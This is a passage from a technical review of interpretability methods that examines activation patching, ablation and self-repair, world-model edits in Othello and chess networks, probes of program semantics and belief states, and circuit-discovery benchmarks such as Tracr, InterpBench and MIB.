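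By this standard, even the effect of the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole activation. The direction may still be right, and Makelov and colleagues supported it with separate evidence about the name movers' attention. Matching the whole activation's effect isn't enough to show that a direction is right, because in this approximation the direction that most strongly affects the output always matches it, however the model encodes the variable.

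### Activations unlike any the model produces

In the small network, the patch set $h_2$ to 2, a value that no input can produce. Grant, Han and colleagues found that common interventions often create such off-distribution activations. If these activations switch on otherwise inactive pathways, the result shows how the model reacts to an abnormal state instead of how it normally computes.

Kumaran and colleagues checked for this in their study of verbal confidence. They compared each activation with its altered version by cosine similarity and by the ratio of their lengths, the norm ratio. They then asked whether the changes were larger than the natural differences between activations at the same token, measured over 3,000 questions. For steering in layer 25 of Gemma 3 27B, the cosines were:

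| Token | Steering at strength 2 | Steering at strength 5 | Lower end of the natural range | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline after the answer | 0.999 | 0.992–0.994 | 0.998 | Clear |
| Next token | 0.998–0.999 | 0.993–0.995 | 0.997 | None |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that all their interventions stayed within natural variation, but only the weaker steering did. The stronger steering produced cosines below the natural range. The gap looks trivial in cosines but is easier to see in angles. A cosine of 0.992 corresponds to a rotation of about 7°, while 95% of natural pairs differ by less than about 4°.

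Their control token gives a better defence, because the stronger steering displaced it about as far without changing confidence. The patching experiment shows the same contrast. The corrupted activations had a cosine of 0.999 with the clean ones at both tokens, yet restoring the newline recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence and restoring the next token recovered −1.4%. General disruption would not obviously have more effect at one token than at its neighbour, though the newline could simply be more sensitive.

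Both measures can also miss a shift in a single direction. For example, if activations always have a value of 0 along some direction, setting that value to 5 in an activation of length 100 gives a cosine of $100/\sqrt{100^2 + 5^2} = 0.999$ and a norm ratio of 1.001. Both are well within the normal range for Gemma, although the model has never produced such an activation. Detecting a dormant route requires checking the directions that later components read. Makelov and colleagues did this for the MLP in GPT-2 and found that, after their patch, its output strongly separated the two orders of names along the direction that guides the name movers, but with the opposite sign from normal.

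Copying activations from real runs reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the combination of donor and base activations may be new even if each part has occurred before. Deliberately testing new combinations increases the risk. Setting A to 1 and B to 2 breaks the copying relation that holds in every normal run, but it is the only way to reveal the extra term. A researcher who wants to describe normal operation can reasonably avoid such states, but one who wants to predict the effect of further interventions has to test them.

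An off-distribution intervention can still be informative, as the low without wind was for Pangu-Weather, because physics determines what should follow. But nobody knows the correct response to an activation that a language model never produces, so an odd result could come from the model's normal mechanism or from its breakdown.

### Ablations that the model compensates for

Ablation can also understate a component's importance. Suppose that one head normally adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and a second head normally adds nothing but adds 1.8 when the first is ablated. Ablating the first head then lowers the logit by only 0.2, and a researcher might dismiss that head as unimportant. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, who showed that backup components in large language models can hide the importance of an ablated component in this way, an effect called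 self-repair. The name movers in GPT-2 small, with their backup heads, are an example.

Researchers can correct for this by holding the later components at their normal outputs during the ablation. In the example, the logit then falls by the full 2. That fall measures what the head contributes directly in a normal run, while the fall of 0.2 measures how much worse the model does without the head. A claim that a component is "necessary" is usually about how the model does without it, and evidence of a direct contribution doesn't support that claim.

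Redundancy can produce the same null result even if no component changes its behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their experiments on Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Replacing the newline's activation with an average had no more effect than doing the same at the control token. But restoring that activation in a corrupted run brought confidence back, and swapping it between questions changed the confidence rating. They suggest that the written reasoning also carries the confidence signal, so the model can do without the newline. In support of this, a probe could decode confidence about as well from the last token of the reasoning as from the newline. Ablating both places together would test the explanation directly.

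In Gemma, they did block several routes at once. With the full prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the rating, stopping the final token from reading the newline changed no more ratings than the control did. Stopping every later token from reading the newline changed 20% of the ratings. Stopping every later token from reading the last token of the answer changed 50%, but only 20% changed when the newline could still read it. So with this prompt, much of the newline's information reaches the final token through the tokens in between.

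Self-repair can also make an intervention look more successful than it is, and this may have happened with the strengthened hurricane in GraphCast. Researchers can't hold the later layers at their normal outputs in that case, because those layers also have to turn the edit into a forecast. Reading out the forecast after each layer would at least show at which layer the balance between wind and pressure appears.

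### Many explanations that fit equally well

Even a clean set of interventions can be consistent with several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation. One task was XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Formulas such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" both compute it, but through different intermediate steps.

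Méloux and colleagues used the two usual approaches to explain a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Starting from the network, they found many different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and several consistent interpretations of the neurons in a given circuit. Starting from the algorithm, they tested only two candidates. Both matched the network perfectly when activations were swapped, and each did so in several places, so the swaps did not identify a unique algorithm or a unique location for it.

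XOR has only four inputs, which give 16 pairs of base and donor, so a wrong explanation can easily match the results by accident. A richer task would rule out more explanations, but it would also allow many more candidates, and nobody can list them all for a language model. In practice, researchers test the few they think of, such as the four algorithms for Alpaca's price comparison, and an algorithm that no one has proposed may fit as well as the best of them.

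The problem is worse if the translation between network and algorithm can take any form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that some translation then matches any network to any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible translation can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's intermediate value, and store it in separate coordinates. After a swap, it can convert the result back into an activation that yields the output the algorithm requires, provided that such an activation exists. A successful intervention may therefore reflect computation done by the translation rather than by the network.

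This happens in practice too. Using flexible translations, the researchers matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task, with 100% accuracy under swaps. They also matched the smallest trained Pythia models to it, although those models can't do the task.

The claim means more if the translation is restricted. A translation that can only rotate the activations, as in distributed alignment search, can't compute much by itself, which fits the failed search in an untrained copy of Alpaca. But a rotation can find a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions, and there is evidence that networks store some information in other ways. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concludes that there is no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. One of its own results suggests a partial answer, because simpler translations were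 enough for a perfect match as training progressed. The simplest translation that works may therefore be evidence about the network, especially when compared with the simplest one that works on an untrained copy.

Restricting the translation removes trivial matches but still leaves competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues assigned variables to groups of neurons, without any elaborate translation, and still found several explanations that fit perfectly. They suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict or control the model, adopt stricter criteria, or require several independent kinds of evidence to agree. The first option is adequate for fixing a particular behaviour, but not for finding out which computation the network performs.

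### Stating the assumptions

In two 2026 position papers, both cited by Kadu and colleagues, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues and, separately, Lin and Liu ask researchers to state what would have to be true for their interventions to single out one explanation. Lin and Liu's title uses the term "identification assumptions" for these conditions. In the experiments above, they would include that the effects of separate heads add up, that backup components stay inactive, and that the model stores a variable along a straight direction. Some of these assumptions can be tested, and stating the others at least shows the reader where the conclusion could fail.

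Kadu and colleagues turn this into a checklist for patching. Researchers should fix the class of explanations they are considering before they look at outputs, record the activations their interventions produce, test predictions on held-out combinations, and report how far each intervention moved the activations. Differences in that distance nearly misled the team. Joint patching at first seemed to be the weaker design for some interactions in 105 of their 185 runs, but their single patches went up to 1.5 times the distance to the donor's activation, while their joint patches stopped at the donor's. When they used the same range for both, the number fell to 9.

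## Games, programs and simulated worlds with a known state

Interventions are much easier to check in a network trained on a small artificial world. The researcher knows all the rules of that world, while the network is trained only on sequences of events from it, such as the moves of a game. If the network's activations encode the current state of the world, a researcher can edit that encoded state and use the rules to work out the correct output. This gives a reference for the network's response, as the fluid simulation did for emulator gradients. The rules don't specify which internal steps should produce the output, so checking those steps requires a network with a known algorithm.

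### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing the current colour of every disc, and a disc can change colour many times.

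Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed the squares played in each game but not the disc colours, the flips or the shape of the board. The trained network's top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

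They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

To test whether the network uses this information, they edited it:

1. Run a partial game through the network.
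2. Choose one square and a new colour for its disc. Call the resulting board $B'$.
3. Adjust the activation $x$ at the latest move until the probe $p$ reports $B'$, using gradient descent on the probe's error $\mathcal{L}$:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

4. Compute the next layer, adjust its activation in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
5. Compare the network's $N$ highest-ranked moves with the $N$ moves that are legal on $B'$.

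The repeated edits are necessary because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still encode the old board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing a single layer had a smaller effect, but in the right direction.

The score is the number of illegal moves on the network's list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 cases with boards that can occur in a legal game and 1,000 with boards that cannot.

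| Edited board | Errors per case without the edit | Errors per case with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Both lists have $N$ entries, so each wrong move counts twice. On reachable boards, the network's errors therefore fell from about 1.3 wrong moves per case to one wrong move in every 17 cases. The starting figure is low because changing one disc affects only a few legal moves.

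The unreachable boards make this result much stronger. No sequence of moves leads to them, so the network cannot have learned their legal moves from examples. There is still a correct answer, as there was for Pangu-Weather's low without wind. There is no obvious reason why a dormant route, which an abnormal activation might switch on, would produce the legal moves of an impossible board. The gradient descent in step 3 also used only the probe and not the legal moves, whereas distributed alignment search learns its direction from the same kind of output that researchers later use to score it.

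### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to label each disc black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained linear probes to label each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. To recover "black" from these labels, a probe has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do.

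When each square is labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty", adding a vector is enough to edit the model's representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for the new label at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

Some of a probe's accuracy comes from information about which squares the players have used, which doesn't require tracking flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates this part from a summary of the moves that keeps every disc in its original colour. Against that baseline, the evidence for a learned board was strongest when the probe labelled discs "mine" and "yours".

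Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of a game, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the full board right. This doesn't fit a simple account in which the network first works out the board and then the moves. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board may be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still worked in these positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to have more than one way to find legal moves.

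### A board built from local rules

Some researchers think Othello-GPT has no coherent model of the game. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and others, who described its computations as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. One such rule might be that when a player places a disc on A4, an opponent's disc on B4 flips if the player already has a disc on C4. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to look for neurons that follow rules about the board.

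This reading is compatible with the successful edits. The network has to work out the board from the moves, and then the legal moves from the board. An edit overwrites the network's representation of the board, so it tests only the second step. Local rules could carry out the whole first step. They could also carry out the second, since whether a move is legal in Othello depends only on the lines through one square. A collection of local rules that covered every case would be a correct way of playing Othello, so the important question is whether the collection has gaps. Unusual games are more likely to reveal gaps than edits to the board are.

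### Chess games between people

Othello-GPT was trained on random games, which cover far more situations than games between people, so it might have learned the board only because its training data were artificial. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on 16 million online chess games between people, one character at a time. A linear probe on the larger network identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% on an untrained copy.

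In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the direction for that piece on that square, and sampled five moves. The table shows the share of moves that were legal.

| | On the real board | On the board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| With the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

An edit that merely discouraged moving the deleted piece would also raise the score from 40.5%, because the unedited network usually output such a move. But after that kind of edit, nearly all moves would also be legal on the real board. Only 85.4% were, compared with 92.0% on the board without the piece, so at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only if the piece was gone, such as moving a queen onto its square. These moves are the best evidence that the edit removed the piece from the board state the network uses. In one example, however,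 the edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

Karvonen notes that earlier attempts to edit an Othello network trained on human games had worked poorly, and suspects that it was trained on too few games. The chess data set was 120 times larger. The results fit this explanation, but chess and Othello differ in other ways, and training the chess network on fewer games would test the explanation directly.

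Karvonen also added a direction representing skilled play to the network's activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger network's win rate against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish from 17% to 43%. The rules of chess don't determine how much the network's play should improve, so there is no reference response to compare this result with.

### Changing what a program means

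A different problem arises if a probe itself computes the information that researchers attribute to the network. Jin and Rinard (2023) studied this problem in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, using Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. Each training example showed five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program that turns each starting grid into its final one. The trained network wrote a correct program for 92% of new examples.

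The training text never showed the grids between start and finish. As the network wrote each command, probes could still partly read from its activations the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. But the activations might contain only the starting grid and a list of the commands so far. A probe trained to predict the intermediate states could then have learned to execute the commands itself.

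Jin and Rinard therefore kept the activations and programs but changed what the commands mean. They ran each program again under the new meanings, which gave different intermediate states, and trained new probes to read those states from the old activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. The table gives the geometric mean of the accuracy for the current state.

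| Probe | Original meaning | Left and right swapped | Every command reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Accuracy fell in every case, which suggests that the activations fit the original meaning better. The stronger probes lost less accuracy when left and right were swapped, perhaps because they can convert one meaning into the other.

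The last column overstates the evidence because the reassignment leaves more to track. Originally, two of the five commands only pick up or put down markers, which the probes don't measure. After the reassignment, all five turn or move the robot. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison, because it produces a mirror image that should be about as hard to follow. With that swap, the gap is 2 to 6 points, and it grew as the network became better at writing programs. This gap could also arise if the network had merely stored the final grids in the prompt, since they show where the robot ends up under the original meaning only.

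Jin and Rinard intervened on the language rather than the network. Their experiment is a good control for probes, but it doesn't show that the network uses the robot's position to choose the next command. Editing the network's representation of the position and checking whether the rest of the program still reaches the required grid would test that.

### Beliefs that can be calculated

In the game and program worlds, the past determines the state exactly. A hidden Markov process is closer to ordinary prediction, because it moves at random between hidden states and an observer sees only the tokens it emits. The best an observer can do is keep a probability for each hidden state, called a belief state. If $\eta$ is the current belief and $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving from one state to another, the new belief is

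$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each position in the cycle a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 0, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as the random digit, because the random digit is 0 only half the time. The next digit is then the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If a 1 follows, the observer knows that a random digit comes next. The chance that the next digit is 0 is one half both at the start and at this point, even though the observer now knows the position exactly. The observer's belief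 state, meaning the probabilities given to the positions, therefore contains more information than is needed to predict the next digit.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of a process with three hidden states. An observer's possible beliefs about the current state form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The researchers recovered this pattern from the network's activations using linear regression, but they did not edit the activations.

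Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did so in November, using the same network. They could calculate the correct next-token probabilities for any belief, so they knew the direction and size of the right response. They compared three ways of finding the part of the activations to edit and reported the mean squared error for each.

| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after an edit |
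|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.21 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression read the beliefs best, yet editing along its directions had almost no effect. The formula for the weight on one independent direction in the activations explains why:

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}.$$

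Here $\mathrm{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the belief, $\sigma^2$ is the direction's variance, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the penalty. Suppose the network uses a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and ignores one with variance 0.000001 and covariance 0.00001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the ignored direction. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights are about 0.5 and 0.001.

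An experimenter could have noticed the failed edits without the calculated probabilities, because the output hardly changed. Only those probabilities show that edits with the penalised probe changed it by nearly the right amount. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by its effect on the output, but they fitted each probe only to read the belief. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) and *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) also test interventions on networks trained on exactly specified processes.

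### Legal turns on an incoherent map

The strongest counter-evidence comes from the networks' outputs. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each given as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The networks almost always chose a legal next turn, but checking whether moves are legal can be a weak test. For example, in a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, picking columns at random gives a legal move more than 99% of the time.

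They therefore tested longer continuations. A model should allow the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, which they called compression, and different continuations after routes that lead to different places, which they called distinction. They applied the same tests to the two Othello networks from the 2022 study, one of which had learned from championship games.

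| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Random walks through Manhattan | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Random Othello | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's gave a much better map. When the researchers replaced 10% of the turns made by the network trained on shortest routes with other legal turns, only 8% of its routes remained valid.

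In the compression test, a pair of routes fails if any of 30 continuations sampled after one route contains a turn that the network gives less than 1% probability after the other. If each continuation independently passed 97.7% of the time, the score would be $0.977^{30} \approx 0.5$, so the random-walk network's score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half its continuations were wrong.

For Othello, these tests support the evidence from the board edits. The successful edits were made in the network trained on random games, which passed the tests almost perfectly. The network trained on championship games failed them, although its top move was legal 95% of the time.

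### An accurate map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk taxi network. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations almost every time. They then "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the direction for its current intersection and adding the direction for one next to the destination. The network chose the correct turn from the new intersection, according to the street map, in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used randomly chosen intersections.

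The map fails partly because the network sometimes misrepresents its current position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions, and most of their variation lies in only 244 dimensions. On long routes unlike those in training, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the signal for another can exceed it. The network then outputs a turn that would be legal at the other intersection but not at the true one. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Position errors therefore explain some of the failures, but with a score of 0.69, many remain unexplained.

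An edit can therefore succeed even in a network that produces incoherent routes. The edit gives the network a position and tests whether the network can use it, while a long route also requires the network to keep track of the position by itself. Weather emulators could in principle fail in the same way during a long rollout.

The original criticism still holds for other taxi networks. The one trained on shortest routes doesn't have an accurate map, so its errors can't be explained as mistakes about its position on one. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in that network, and teleportation usually worked for only 15%.

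Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested how networks already trained on Othello learn a new task. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks a little further on a small sample. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to different games that end in the same position. The transformer scored 0.70 out of a perfect 1, no better than one with no previous Othello training (0.71). The networks also tended to give two different boards the same label if the same moves were legal on both.

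This result doesn't contradict the edits either. Further training may use whatever information is easiest to reach, and a network could use the full board in its middle layers but pass on little more than the legal moves. Shai and colleagues found something similar in a process where different beliefs often give the same prediction: they could read the beliefs from all layers together but not from the last one. Nobody has shown that this explains the Othello result. Comparing further training from the middle and final layers would help test this explanation.

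The orbit network that produced nonsensical force laws is a different case, because nobody had successfully edited a force inside it, and it could predict positions without one. Liu and colleagues found forces after they shortened the network's input, so the form of the training task affects which state a network learns.

### What carries over to ordinary text

Size alone doesn't seem to prevent a language model from learning the layout of an Othello board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found that all of them learned the layout.

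Emneby and colleagues tested whether states can be edited as successfully in a model trained on ordinary text, using birth years in Llama-2-7B. They copied the activation's component along one direction from one person's name to another's, and counted the source person's birth year as the correct answer. The root-mean-square error in the predicted decade fell from 3.7 decades without an edit to 2.7 with the penalised probe and 2.5 with distributed alignment search. The edits moved predictions towards the correct answer but were much less successful than the board edits. Some of the remaining error may arise because the model gets some birth years wrong even without an edit.

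Researchers can also prompt an existing language model with sequences generated by an artificial process. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that patching in a different belief about the hidden state steered the predictions for two kinds of hidden Markov process. In OLMo-2-1B, however, even replacing the whole activation had no effect, although the belief was easy to decode. A model might also predict such sequences from the last few tokens without tracking any belief, so *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses predictors that do this as a baseline.

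*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses a setup closer to normal training. A teacher model wrote natural-looking documents while the researchers steered it through eight hidden states, and a student model learned from the text alone. A linear probe read the correct beliefs about the hidden state from the student's activations, with some noise. Editing those beliefs would be a natural next step, because the researchers know the process the text should follow.

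The training data may matter more than the architecture. Networks trained on random games and random walks were the most coherent, and ordinary text is more like championship games, since people write only a small, selective part of what they could. The chess results suggest that enough human data can compensate, but Karvonen's edits tested only whether the network uses its representation of the board. A compression test on the same network would show whether it forms the same representation when different sequences of moves lead to the same position.

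Text also describes many worlds with different rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies a small version of this problem in transformers trained on several variants of Othello at once. It tests whether a probe fitted to one variant can be used to edit the model's representation of the board in another.

These results support a narrower claim than "language models understand the world". *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) examines Andrew Ng's argument, based on the Othello work, that language models have a qualified form of understanding. It accepts that the edits show the model has learned a representation of the board that plays a role in its predictions, but argues that calling this representation a world model adds no further evidence of understanding.

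For most text, researchers must also guess which state to look for. In Othello, they knew the state of the board, so they could tell that "black" and "white" were the wrong labels and try others. If an edit fails in a model of ordinary text, the model may lack the state, or the researcher may have described it in the wrong terms.

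## Testing intervention methods on networks with a known algorithm

The rules of Othello don't show which attention head in Othello-GPT is the right one, so nobody can tell if a patching experiment identifies the wrong one. Researchers therefore test the patching method on networks they build, whose internal steps they already know.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of operation. One changes each token's value separately, as an MLP does, and the other averages values over selected tokens, as an attention head does.

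Their main example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It marks each "x" with 1 and everything else with 0, then averages the marks up to the current token:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the operations and the values they pass on.
2. List every value that each operation could produce.
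3. Translate each operation into an MLP or an attention head.
4. Assign these components to layers in an order that respects their dependencies.
5. Give each variable its own directions in the residual stream.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

In the finished network, the residual stream has 14 numbers per token. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. An MLP in the first layer computes the mark, and an attention head in the second layer computes the fraction. A method for finding circuits should return that MLP and that head, and any other result is an error in the method.

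However, these networks are unusual in that most of their weights are zero, so a method could do well just by ignoring components whose weights are all zero.

### Training a network around a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers with more natural weights for *InterpBench*, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the circuit that chooses between Mary and John. They built on interchange intervention training, which trains a network until swapping its activations has the same effect as swapping the matching variables in the program.

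This leaves a loophole. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$, and a network computes

$$y = h_1 + h_2 - h_3, \qquad h_1 = 3x + 2, \quad h_2 = h_3 = x.$$

Only $h_1$ is meant to be in the circuit. With a base input of 1 and a donor input of 4, swapping $h_1$ changes the output from 5 to 14, as it should. But swapping $h_2$ changes the output from 5 to 8, so a component outside the circuit also affects it. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a training penalty for changes in output caused by swapping such components. They trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until swaps inside and outside the circuit gave the right output every time on validation data.

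The resulting circuits are still not perfectly known. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuit affected the output. Components outside the circuit can contribute a constant, which swapping leaves unchanged but zeroing removes.

### How well the methods find the circuit

Gupta and colleagues tested three families of methods on the 16 networks. Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) patches connections between components and removes those that hardly matter. Subnetwork probing learns which parts to keep by gradient descent. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every patch from a gradient,

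$$L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{base}} \approx (a_{\text{donor}} - a_{\text{base}})^T\,\nabla_a L,$$

where $a$ is the activation and $L$ the score of the output. This is the same linear approximation as in a tangent-linear model. A variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients over several steps between two inputs.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing on components. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison on circuits that people had worked out by hand found little difference between the two methods. Plain EAP did poorly. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, although 16 networks are too few to show that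 the two are equally good.

Later studies used the same benchmark to examine errors and try new methods. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that 72% to 81% of the errors made by three methods, including EAP and EAP-IG, were missed connections rather than spurious ones. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues trained a second network on the known circuits of 25 transformers and tested it on 16 others. Its median AUROC was 0.946. A method adapted from work on graph networks, which needs no known circuits for training, scored 0.950.

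Tan and colleagues also found that, of the 84 InterpBench networks they considered, 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others. An average over all 84 would therefore count some circuits many times.

### A benchmark with one known circuit

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses ordinary pretrained models. Its first track compares methods for finding circuits. A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the logit difference it recovers, on a scale from 0 (the network with everything ablated) to 1 (the full network). Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. The distance score is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 across these sizes, so 0 is best.

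Only one network in this track has a known circuit, an InterpBench-style transformer trained on the Mary-and-John task. The table compares its results with the distance scores of two pretrained models on the same task.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
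| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2, but it did worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each connection separately, so it can miss joint effects. The second reason can't explain why EAP did better, because EAP also treats connections separately and only approximates the effects that exact patching measures. Running both methods on the same examples would test whether the smaller number of examples explains the difference.

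The results also differ from those of Gupta and colleagues, who found that ACDC, a patching method, worked well and plain EAP didn't. This may be because ACDC is not the same as patching every connection once, or because a single network is a small sample. Even the random ranking's score differed from the expected 0.5 by 0.06.

The second track tests whether a method can find a particular variable. It relies on hypotheses about the algorithm and, for the Mary-and-John task, also on four attention heads from the published GPT-2 circuit. One hypothesis is that models add two-digit numbers by carrying a one. If so, copying the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, into 17 + 25, where it is 1, should change the answer from 42 to 32.

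Distributed alignment search generally did best in this track, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than individual neurons. But interventions on the carry produced the predicted answer only 65% of the time even at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, and were at chance in Gemma-2 2B. Mueller and colleagues note that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form the methods can't find. Testing the methods on a network built to carry the one would show whether they can find such a variable when it exists.

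The same ambiguity affects the results of a competition held on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using nonlinear translations improved substantially at finding variables. But a flexible enough translation can match an algorithm even to an untrained network, so without a known variable it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from finding variables the network uses.

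### A score that prefers the worse circuit

Entries in the circuit track aimed for higher faithfulness. For example, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept connections whose estimated effects were consistent across resampled data. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness is a good guide for choosing between circuits. They ran four search methods on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in pretrained models with published circuits. For pairs of equally large circuits, they checked whether the one with output probabilities closer to the full model's also gave the full model's answer more often on new prompts (or, in one task, gave a correct answer more often). The table shows how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on new prompts.

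| Replacement for signals outside the circuit | Built networks | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Average activations | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

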